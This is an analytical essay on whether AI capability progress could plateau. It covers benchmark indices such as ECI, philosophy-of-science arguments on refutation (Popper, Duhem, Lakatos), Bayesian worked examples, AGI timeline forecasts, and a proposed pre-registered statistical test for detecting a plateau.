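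The third and most important objection is that some tasks may be impossible. An agent may fail because it lacks a password, needs a colleague's decision or has instructions that make no sense, and a better model would fail too. If 30% of OpenAI's tasks were like this, the 46% of all two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed in October would be 66% of the feasible ones. Repeating the calculation for feasible tasks alone gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in March and 78 minutes in October. The apparent stall in reliability would disappear, and the gap between benchmark and office would shrink to about a fifth of its size, though it would still be large. The 30% is only an assumption, but these results depend heavily on the true share, which would be easy to collect.

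The time a task takes in a benchmark may also differ from the time it takes in a company. Someone new to a piece of code needs longer than a colleague who wrote it, so a job that takes an hour in a company can count as a day's work in a benchmark.

Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had argued that exponential growth on METR's time horizons, ECI and similar measures suggests very short timelines. The chart is good evidence against treating benchmark hours as working hours, but it does little to rebut the claim that AI is improving, because OpenAI's own figures show success on long real tasks at least doubling in seven months.

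### How an index can rise while an ability stands still

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI, which fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The fit finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. It gives each model only one C, so it treats each model as equally capable at everything.

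Suppose the index weights ten benchmarks equally, and from one generation to the next models gain 10 points of ability on nine of them and none on the tenth, which tests judgement. The index's fitted C rises by about 9, only slightly less than if all ten had improved. The lack of progress on the tenth benchmark shows up only as a poor fit between its actual and expected scores. If the index contains no test of judgement, C rises by the full 10.

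A very hard test has even less influence. Ho and colleagues point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0% on a benchmark too difficult for them. The curve is almost flat there, so the scores hardly affect the estimate of C. If every model scored zero on a benchmark of useful evaluation designs, that benchmark would leave the index almost unchanged whether or not models were improving at the task.

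Correlations between tests can reveal this kind of divergence. If abilities rise and fall together across models, a single general factor explains most of the differences between models. With two tests, that factor accounts for 95% of the variation in scores if their correlation is 0.9, and 75% if it is 0.5. A falling share would suggest that the abilities were diverging. It wouldn't show that either had stopped improving, since companies might have begun to specialise.

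Even without this problem, the size of a step on an index is hard to interpret. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree means the same amount of extra heat. A small step on a benchmark may reflect a giant leap in ability, or the reverse. So nobody knows whether the 15 points between 126 and 141 were as large an improvement as those between 147 and 162, and the claim that progress "doubled" depends on the scale. Stretching or squeezing a scale can turn a steady rise into an accelerating one, but it can't turn a rise into a standstill. Lewis's argument therefore weakens claims that progress has accelerated or "nearly" stopped more than it weakens the finding that capability is still rising.

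### A plateau confined to judgement

If AI stopped improving only at judgement, its proofs and programs would keep getting better and most capability indices would keep rising. The plateau would appear in repeated tests of the kind that METR ran in November. Several generations of models would propose evaluations, plan experiments or assess arguments, and researchers applying the same standard would rate the latest no higher than the earliest. The models would also have to score well below the best humans, despite developers' attempts to improve them. Nobody has such a series of results yet. Epoch AI would like to include more benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics in its work on acceleration, but few such benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models.

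The effects would also show in how people spend their time. At OpenAI, agents might monitor nearly every training run and write most of the code, while researchers spend more and more of the day choosing experiments and finding errors in work that looks complete. Success rates on delegated tasks could approach 100% simply because researchers have learned which tasks not to delegate.

The overall pace of research would eventually level off too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who use the company's best internal model say it makes them about 12 times as productive, although progress has only about doubled. The first number comes from informal polls, which are a shaky source, but both could be true if AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the other 45% as slow as before. Making AI infinitely fast at its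 55% would then raise the pace only from 2 times the old rate to 2.2. Some of the remaining 45% would be waiting for experiments to run, which more chips could shorten. If the rest were judgement and AI never got better at it, a company's research would hardly speed up even if its computing power doubled every year and its models broke records in mathematics.

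## What a lasting plateau would and would not prove

Suppose that capability stopped rising for several model generations, short of general intelligence, while companies kept adding compute and experience. Critics of the sufficiency thesis could then offer a short refutation:

1. If scale and experience are enough, capability will keep rising while they grow.
2. Scale and experience grew, but capability stopped rising.
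3. Therefore scale and experience are not enough.

The third line follows from the first two. But the first line depends on several unstated conditions, and a supporter of the thesis can resist the conclusion by denying any of them.

### The hidden premises

The argument assumes that the relevant inputs grew, which total spending may not show. Between 2023 and 2025, for example, total spending was a poor guide to OpenAI's pretraining compute.

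It also assumes that developers used the inputs competently. In one of Khatri and colleagues' RL runs, rounding errors lowered the ceiling, and extra compute could not have made up for them.

Another premise is that the inputs reached the amount needed. The claim that today's methods are enough doesn't strictly imply that capability will rise smoothly, since it could stay flat through a hundredfold increase in compute and then start rising again.

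Finally, the measure has to be sound. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite a 2023 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that an ability can seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score it. The same scoring can produce a false plateau before the apparent jump. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last. Models that get 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of steps wrong will complete the task about 0%, 0%, 0.6%, 8% and 28% of the time, respectively. Someone who saw only the first three scores would report a plateau, although the error rate had already fallen by three quarters.

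A critic can be fairly sure of each premise and still have a weak argument. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is only 41%. The thesis might still be false, but this argument wouldn't show it.

### Refutation and repair

In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) describes how a test of Einstein's theory of gravitation impressed him in 1919. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to see whether its gravity shifted their apparent positions. Finding no shift would have refuted the theory. Popper could think of no comparable test for the theory of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler's theory could account for a man who drowns a child as easily as for one who dies trying to save a child. Popper concluded that a scientific theory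 has to rule something out, and that a successful prediction counts in its favour only if it could easily have failed.

The scaling law meets this standard, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that a more important claim, that new abilities emerge unpredictably as the loss falls, does not. Many supporters of scaling also believe this claim, but they don't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so no result can prove them wrong. OpenAI has named the loss at which it expects new abilities, but almost any new skill would confirm its forecast.

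Decades before Popper's lecture, the physicist Pierre Duhem had explained in *Physical Theory and Experiment* why a failed prediction rarely shows which assumption is wrong. Newton and his followers thought that light consisted of fast particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem pointed out that physicists had derived the failed prediction from the particle hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as how matter attracts the particles. Foucault had shown that at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which one. Duhem thought that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the experiment if they had cared to.

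The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out this kind of inference as a formula. Applied to the plateau, it becomes:

If the thesis and all four premises are true, capability rises. So if capability does not rise, the thesis or at least one of the premises is false.

At least one of the five is false, and logic alone can't determine which.

Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the body apart, unlike a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. AI researchers can test the parts of a small model separately by retraining it many times with one part changed each time. With the largest models they are closer to Duhem's doctor, because each training run costs too much to repeat for every possible cause of a plateau.

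Blaming one of the other assumptions is sometimes the right response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two well-known cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Their calculations of the planet's position led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation for an irregularity in Mercury's orbit and proposed a planet called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. The irregularity wasn't explained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

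Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could look for the planets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted this kind of rescue if it led to new predictions that could fail. By that standard, blaming poor training data is just an excuse unless a developer predicts how much the loss should fall with better data and then trains a model on such data.

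In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) argued that Popper had underestimated how stubborn good scientists are. They work in research programmes, each with a "hard core" of ideas that they refuse to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Physicists were right to keep Newton's theory, for example, even though it couldn't properly explain the moon's motion when it was published. Lakatos judges a programme by whether its adjustments lead to surprising predictions that come true. If researchers only ever explain failures after the event, he calls the programme degenerating.

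In Lakatos's terms, the hard core of the sufficiency thesis is the idea that general learning methods can turn compute and experience into intelligence. Its protective belt includes assumptions about which data and which stage of training matter most. The companies adjusted this belt when they shifted from larger pretraining runs to RL, and the adjustment worked well by Lakatos's standard because large gains followed. It would be a bad sign for the thesis if its supporters offered a new explanation for each disappointing model and no gains followed.

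The same standard applies to critics. When models master a test that was supposed to require a missing ingredient, a critic can fairly propose a harder test. But if this happens repeatedly, and each prediction of failure holds for only a year, the idea that an ingredient is missing becomes less plausible.

Lakatos also warned against judging a research programme quickly, because it may take decades to succeed and a failing one can recover. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) adds that people can usually judge a programme clearly only in hindsight. A plateau of three or four years could therefore be a good reason to move money and researchers elsewhere long before it settled whether the approach could work. Lakatos said that there is no refutation without a better theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that he meant this as a general rule, because he seems to have thought people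 could reasonably give up Marxism without a replacement. Critics may therefore deserve a hearing even if they can't supply the missing ingredient.

### How far a plateau should change someone's mind

A plateau can be strong evidence against the thesis without strictly refuting it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a plateau would be if the thesis were false than if it were true. An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the first hidden premise, that the inputs grew.

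Suppose an observer gives the thesis a 60% chance of being true and assumes that an ingredient is missing if it is false. If the thesis is false, the observer puts the chance of a plateau at 50%, because the missing ingredient may not matter until later. If the thesis is true and the observer knows that the inputs grew, the chance is only 5%, since a plateau would require incompetence, a bad measure or a long flat stretch before the next rise. If the thesis is true but the observer can't check the inputs, the chance is 35%, because a hidden shortage could also flatten the curve.

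Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 600 in which the thesis is true and 400 in which an ingredient is missing.

| | Observer knows that inputs grew | Observer can't check the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a plateau where the thesis is true | 30 | 210 |
| Worlds with a plateau where an ingredient is missing | 200 | 200 |
| Chance that the thesis is true, given a plateau | 30 / 230 = 13% | 210 / 410 = 51% |

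A flat curve is strong evidence against the thesis if training compute kept growing, but only weak evidence if compute stalled. When training compute is secret, outsiders can't tell which happened, so a plateau is much less informative to them.

The second column slightly overstates the support for the thesis, because a hidden shortage would also flatten the curve in some worlds where an ingredient is missing. The 35% corresponds to a one-in-three chance of a shortage, if a shortage produced a flat curve 95% of the time. Applying the same reasoning to the other worlds raises their 50% to 65% and lowers the final probability of the thesis from 51% to 45%.

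Confidence in the thesis after a plateau also depends on confidence before it. Someone who started at 90% would still be at 47% after a plateau with known inputs. Two people who started with different levels of confidence could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether to keep investing.

### Two ways to escape the refutation

A supporter of scaling can respond to a plateau by saying that there hasn't been enough scale yet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) observes that researchers committed to deep learning may blame failures on a lack of compute or data, and compares them to Lakatos's scientists. The reply may be true, but unless the supporter says how much scale would be enough, no training run can count against it, because the next one could always be larger.

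Failing to produce general intelligence at one scale doesn't refute the claim that some amount of scale will produce it, because a larger amount might. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the same problem with the sentence "unicorns exist". Failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't refute it, because there might be one somewhere else. If the claim about scale names an amount, there is a limit to how far researchers have to scale to test it. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, though they don't predict that general intelligence will appear there.

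The amount can be a range. Suppose a supporter gives the thesis a 60% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is, general intelligence is equally likely to arrive during each of the next six tenfold increases in compute. If three tenfold increases pass without it, the supporter's confidence should fall to 43%. After five it should be 20%, and after six it should be zero. If compute grew fivefold a year, all six increases would take less than nine years. The supporter could still extend the range, but would need a reason other than the failure itself.

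The other way to protect the thesis is to count whatever ends the plateau as part of the recipe. Suppose researchers invent a new architecture and capability starts rising again. Supporters might say that "scale and experience" always included better architectures. If the plateau had continued, they could have said that researchers hadn't found the right architecture yet. Defended this way, the thesis can't be refuted by either outcome, and Popper would say that it is no longer scientific.

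They can avoid this by listing beforehand what they would not count. Sutton partly does this by ruling out hand-built knowledge. If a plateau ended only after engineers had built in such knowledge, he would have been wrong.

It would also matter whether people or a model invented the new architecture. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of the critics' position, in which current systems can neither reach general intelligence nor invent the architectures that would. If a model trained by today's methods designed the new architecture without human help, supporters could fairly say that those methods had been enough to get there, but not if the idea had come from people.

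Each escape protects only some versions of the thesis.

| Version of the thesis | "Not enough scale yet" | "The new architecture was part of the recipe" |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs keep producing more capable systems | No protection, because capability stopped rising while inputs grew | No protection, because more inputs didn't end the plateau |
| Today's methods are enough for general intelligence | Protected until the inputs reach the stated amount | No protection if people had to invent the architecture |
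| Scale and experience are enough with better algorithms | Protected | Protected, but against every possible result unless supporters say what they would exclude |

Someone who uses the first escape to defend today's methods must believe that adding more inputs has stopped improving capability but will later improve it again, all the way to general intelligence. This combination is odd but possible, and anyone who holds it should be able to explain why progress stopped and why it will resume.

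### From a plateau to an ingredient

Even a sound refutation would show only that something was missing. That could be one or more of the mechanisms that critics have proposed, or something less fundamental, such as a reward that measures the right thing or a method that learns more from each example.

In the example with known inputs, the plateau raised the probability of a missing ingredient from 40% to 87%. If the observer had divided the 40% equally among five candidate ingredients, each would rise from 8% to about 17%. A critic therefore could not use the plateau as evidence for one candidate over the other four.

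Which tasks have stalled is a better clue, because the candidate explanations imply different patterns. Suppose progress has stopped mainly in jobs where know-how builds up over months. The observer might give this pattern a 60% chance if continual learning is the missing ingredient and a 10% chance under every other explanation. The probability that continual learning is the missing ingredient would then rise from 17% to 56%.

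But several causes can produce the same pattern. Jobs in which know-how builds up slowly also tend to provide few results that a developer can grade, so a shortage of training tasks might stall progress on the same jobs. Companies may also have neglected these jobs in favour of programming. If the observer thought these explanations fitted nearly as well, the pattern would be much weaker evidence for the continual learning explanation.

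People also disagree about what a failure shows. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace this disagreement to different ideas of intelligence. Researchers who see intelligence as one general capacity tend to treat failures at planning or causal reasoning as missing components that engineers can add. Those who see it as many separate capacities, each tied to its own setting, are more likely to conclude that current AI is the wrong kind of system. On that second view, an overall plateau could consist of many unrelated stalls, and one new component would be unlikely to end them all.

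A much stronger test is to add one component and see whether the plateau ends. Researchers would train the old design and the new one on the same data with the same compute. If only the new one improved, and it lost its advantage when they removed the component, they could be confident that the component had made the difference. A critic who had predicted which component would help and on which tasks would deserve more credit than one who explained the success afterwards, just as astronomers earned credit for calculating Neptune's position before anyone found it.

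The researchers should also give the old design ten or a hundred times as much compute. If it caught up, the component would be a way to save compute, not a missing ingredient. If it stayed flat, the case for a missing ingredient would be strong, though a supporter of the old design could still argue that it needed a thousand times as much.

The games of ARC-AGI-3 provide a small example of this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra fell well short of a perfect score when it had only its own notes, but preserving its reasoning between moves raised its score to nearly 100%. The weights were the same both times, so the lower score did not show that the model needed to update them. As with the rounding errors in Khatri's experiments, the fix was more ordinary than a new kind of learning.

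### Neural networks before 2012

The history of neural networks is a reason not to conclude too quickly from poor results that a method lacks some ingredient. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the basic algorithms and methods of deep learning existed in the 1980s but became effective only in the 2010s, with bigger datasets and the parallel processing of graphics chips. In between, many researchers gave up on neural networks and turned to other approaches.

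In 2012 a network called AlexNet, which Ilya Sutskever helped build, won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. AlexNet's makers trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two graphics chips. Many earlier image collections held only thousands or tens of thousands of pictures.

In 2005, neural networks were held back largely by a lack of compute and data, but a critic could have argued persuasively that the approach itself lacked something essential. Other methods were still often better, even though the computing power that a given sum could buy had grown about a thousandfold since 1985, assuming it doubled every two years.

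AlexNet isn't a pure example of scaling. It also used units that trained faster than older ones, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. These additions mainly helped the network make better use of more data and computing power, and its basic design and learning method were decades old, though a critic could still call these additions missing ingredients.

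The critic would have been counting the wrong inputs. Computers in general had become much faster, but few people were training large networks on them, and labelled images were still scarce. In terms of the earlier example, the critic would have been using the first column of the table when the second was more appropriate. Supporters in 2005 who said that there hadn't been enough scale yet would have been right, although their claim would have been hard to test if they couldn't say how much was enough.

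Other programmes that relied on adding more of the same input never reached their goal. Cyc tried to give computers common sense by having people write down an enormous number of facts and rules. Sarma and colleagues put its funding at roughly $500 million over a decade, and it did not lead to general intelligence. Its supporters could also have said they needed more. The history of neural networks therefore shows that "not enough yet" can be right, but gives little idea of how often it is.

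It is also an imperfect parallel for a plateau in the late 2020s. Neural networks were neglected before 2012, whereas companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. After a long plateau, nobody could say the method had never been seriously tried. Supporters could still say that the supply of a particular input, such as good text or tasks with reliable rewards, had not kept up with the others, but they would need to show that adding more of it helped.

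### Would continued progress prove the thesis?

If a plateau would count against the thesis, continued progress must count in its favour, though by less. In the example with known inputs, capability keeps rising in 570 of the 600 worlds where the thesis is true and in 200 of the 400 where an ingredient is missing. Continued progress therefore raises the probability of the thesis from 60% to 74%, while a plateau would lower it to 13%. When the observer can't check the inputs, continued progress raises the probability only to 66%.

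The gain is modest because critics also expect progress to continue for a while. Another few years of progress would add less than the same calculation suggests, because if an ingredient is missing and no plateau has appeared yet, the plateau probably lies further ahead. Progress is more informative when critics have made a risky prediction. Suppose they had been 90% sure that models would stall on a certain task, and models then mastered it. Only 40 of their 400 worlds would fit that result, and the probability of the thesis would rise to 93%. Even then, the result would count only against the critics' claim about the ingredient they thought the task required.

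Oldenburg and colleagues recall an older objection to treating each advance as a step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared treating advances this way to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey does get closer with every branch, and a chart of its height would rise steadily until it reached the top of the tree. The comparison doesn't show that AI faces a similar limit, but it explains why we can't tell from a rising curve whether the method behind it will reach the goal.

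Developers also change their architectures, data and training methods from one model to the next, so continued progress is weak evidence that today's methods would have been enough.

Experience can never prove that more inputs will always bring more capability, because the next training run might bring none. One success would prove that today's methods are enough for general intelligence, but a developer would have to reach it by increasing only the inputs and keeping today's methods unchanged. No company is likely to try this, because it would have to ignore every better algorithm found along the way.

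## How likely is a plateau, and how could one be tested for?

The best-known forecasts about AI are dates by which it will reach some level of ability. Predicting an early date is different from predicting that progress won't stall or that current methods are enough, though people often treat them as the same.

### Will progress stall?

Official bodies include a stall among possible futures without giving it a probability. The OECD, for example, includes one in its scenarios for 2030, which are meant for planning rather than as forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also give no odds, but they list five conditions that could bring on another "AI winter": a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, considers a stall possible but unlikely. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 40%,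 and the difference matters to anyone planning for a stall.

The third report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100) comes closer to identifying a limit. A panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford published it on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running into data and compute constraints, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning. The panel also expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

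So the panel describes gains that continue but come from different sources. That fits 2024 and 2025 well but 2026 less well, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply that year.

Recent track records favour people who expected progress to continue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. But no plateau occurred in those 18 months, so the results can't show who is good at predicting one. Someone who always forecast continued progress would have looked as skilful as someone who could tell when a plateau was coming.

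History doesn't give a firm probability either, because the estimate depends on when the count starts. Suppose a forecaster begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the yearly chance of a lasting plateau, and then sees n years without one. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Neither AlexNet in 2012 nor GPT-4 in 2023 is clearly the right starting point. If the count starts with AlexNet, n is 14 and the chance of a plateau starting by the end of 2030 (m = 4) is 4/19, or 21%. If it starts with GPT-4, n is 3 and the chance is 4/8, or 50%.

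### Will current methods be enough?

In early 2025, 76% of respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The mathematical results of 2026 are a reason to be less confident in this view, but they don't refute it. The respondents were not predicting a stall, since methods that eventually fall short of general intelligence can still bring years of progress. It is unclear whether the large increase in reinforcement learning since then counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

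Sarma and colleagues report that in another 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, has now been proved with Claude's help. One success can't show that 30% was unreasonable, but it is evidence that the more sceptical experts were too pessimistic about mathematics.

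People who expect general intelligence soon don't necessarily think current methods are enough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects it within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Yet in April he listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as problems that researchers still had to solve. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, took a similar position in Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He expected general intelligence around 2028 and discussed the new architectures it would need.

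### When will human-level AI arrive?

The answer depends heavily on how the milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the milestones sound similar.

Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI" would also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that in December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, he was still comfortable with that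 estimate in September 2026. In late November he gave a provisional 65% for minimal AGI before 2028.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made its largest recent revision to its timelines on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

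Their main reason is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their own model in which AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
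| Extend the growth in AI's benefit to software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of AI's benefit exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods aren't independent. Most extend recent trends, and several rely on Anthropic's data. The earliest date also comes from an unusual set of runs, because in August the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was below 4% even in the model's most aggressive version. Extending research taste (roughly, skill at choosing what to investigate) in a straight line assumes steady growth in the kind of judgement that models lacked in METR's November tests, so this method can't detect whether progress in judgement will stall.

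The group's dates have also moved a lot in a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, less than three months before the sharp revision, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident.

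Others are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, expects no general intelligence this decade.

### Why a date doesn't give the chance of a plateau

Suppose two forecasters agree that human-level AI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. They can still disagree about everything else.

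| Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives before 2028 | 50% | 50% |
| It arrives later, without a plateau first | 40% | 10% |
| A shortage or deliberate limits stop progress first | 5% | 15% |
| Progress plateaus first although inputs keep growing | 5% | 25% |

Forecaster B thinks a plateau is five times as likely as A does, although both give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028. That shared estimate only limits the chance of a plateau before human-level AI to at most 50%, because such a plateau can't happen if human-level AI arrives before 2028.

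A late forecast for human-level AI also doesn't tell us whether the forecaster expects a plateau. Someone who forecasts it for 2045 may expect slow, steady progress, or a ten-year plateau followed by a breakthrough. Anyone who wants the probability of a plateau has to ask for it separately, and define a plateau precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened.

### A statistical definition of a plateau

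*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise definition for a much shorter process. The researchers made agents keep working on a task until the agents had used a set amount of context, then restarted them from scratch with a larger budget. Accuracy usually improved at first, then levelled off or fell.

For each increase in the budget, they calculated a lower bound on the gain:

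C = d − z × s × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Here d is the average gain across the tested tasks, and s is its standard error, estimated by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the results thousands of times. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645. The last factor corrects for testing n tasks from a fixed benchmark of N. The plateau begins after the last increase for which C is above zero.

They applied this to one model, Qwen3-235B, on 189 of 1,909 search tasks, with token budgets from 64,000 to 128,000. The first three increases brought statistically significant gains. For the last increase, from 112,000 to 128,000, C was −4.5 percentage points, so they put the plateau at 112,000 tokens.

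The definition compares the same tasks at each step, which removes much of the noise, but it treats a failure to detect a gain as a plateau. Suppose 20% of tasks change between right and wrong at each step, in either direction. With 189 tasks, the average gain then has to exceed about 5 points to count as significant. A real gain of 3 points would usually look like a plateau, and a smaller test would make plateaus even easier to find.

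A test of progress over years should therefore reverse the burden of proof. Instead of failing to show a gain, researchers would have to show that any gain was smaller than an amount they had fixed beforehand. That requires an upper bound on the gain:

U = d + 1.645 × s

Showing a plateau would require U to be below the threshold. If 20% of tasks change, as before, a test with 189 tasks couldn't show that the gain was below 5 points, even if the measured gain were zero. If the true gain were zero, a test with about 500 tasks would have an 80% chance of showing that it was below 5 points.

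The test would need other changes because Li and colleagues controlled the budget and held the model fixed. In a test lasting several years, companies would decide how much compute to use, and each new model would differ from the last in many ways. Auditors would have to verify the inputs, and the test would have to include several models so that one disappointing release didn't decide the result. Researchers would also have to set the test dates in advance, because if they checked every month and stopped at the first flat result, they would eventually find one by chance.

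### A test that could be registered in advance

A workable test could use the four conditions for a plateau, with a number for each.

| Element | Rule | Figures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The largest training run grows at least 27-fold at two or more companies | Recent growth of fivefold a year would give 125-fold |
| Duration | Three years and at least three model generations | The best ECI score once stayed flat for 11 months |
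| Index | The upper bound on the rise in the best ECI score is below 6 points | The best score was 162.5 in June; the recent pace would add 45 points |
| Held-out tasks | The upper bound on the gain is below 5 percentage points in a given area | Researchers would have to write these tasks |

The input rule requires training compute, counting pretraining and RL together, to grow at a rate equivalent to threefold a year. This allows for some slowdown but not a near-halt in training. Pretraining data would also have to grow, by about fivefold in total if it kept pace with the square root of compute. Auditors would also count new RL tasks of suitable difficulty. If any of these inputs fell short, or if a law capped training runs, the test would not count for or against the methods.

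Companies could keep the absolute figures secret but would have to agree beforehand to publish the growth multiples, because a registered test would be of little use if a company could remove the crucial number at the end. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes a similar omission in METR's work at Anthropic, where the public report leaves out the evidence for METR's conclusion about training compute. Auditors would also need access to the best internal models, since a company that stopped releasing models would otherwise seem to have stopped improving them.

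If the three years had begun in June 2026, the index would count as flat only if researchers could be confident that the best score in June 2029 was below 168.5. At 15 points a year, the best score would reach 207.5, and even at the slower pace before April 2024 it would reach 186.5. If the margin of error on the rise were 4 points, the measured rise over the three years would have to be below 2 points. The organisers would also have to freeze how the index is calculated, so that later changes to its benchmarks couldn't create or hide a rise.

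One year is too short to test for a plateau. A one-year test with a threshold of 2 points would have come close to indicating a plateau in early 2024, just before progress sped up. Within three years of GPT-4's release, the best score had risen by at least 28 points.

The index should be paired with held-out tasks, because it can rise even if one ability does not improve. An independent body would write the tasks, keep them secret and run the tests. The tasks would cover programming and mathematics, research judgement, physical planning in unfamiliar settings, and jobs in which know-how builds up over months. Critics expect different missing ingredients to matter in these areas. Experts would grade research judgement without knowing which model or person had produced the work.

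The best model should start between 20% and 60% in each area, so that scores have room to rise and aren't stuck at zero. Even that may not leave enough room, since scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). If the best model passed 90% in an area, the test there would end with a finding of no plateau. Jobs that last months would be too expensive to run 500 times. With 100 of them, the threshold would have to rise to about 11 points to keep the same chance of confirming a standstill.

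If the inputs grew while the index and every task area stayed flat, the plateau would be general. If only judgement stayed flat, the plateau would be confined to judgement. If an upper bound was above its threshold, the test would not have shown a plateau, even if the chart looked flat. To call a plateau persistent, auditors would also need evidence that developers had seriously tried to end it, for example by trying new training methods at large scale.

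Before the test began, supporters and critics would each publish a probability for every outcome. The Bayesian comparison in the previous section requires these probabilities, and publishing them in advance would prevent either side from deciding afterwards that it had expected the result.

### Watching the $10 billion training runs

Sarma and colleagues propose the simpler test of watching what happens when training runs cost $10 billion or more. They would look mainly for reliable performance on unfamiliar reasoning, on tasks that require an understanding of causes, and on long problems with many steps. They are less interested in whether the loss keeps falling, because both sides expect better benchmark scores. If models were still brittle on these kinds of problems despite a massive increase in compute, that would strengthen the case that the architecture is insufficient.

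The proposal usefully specifies an amount and rightly focuses on unfamiliar tasks. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to distinguish real generalisation from sophisticated interpolation between training examples.

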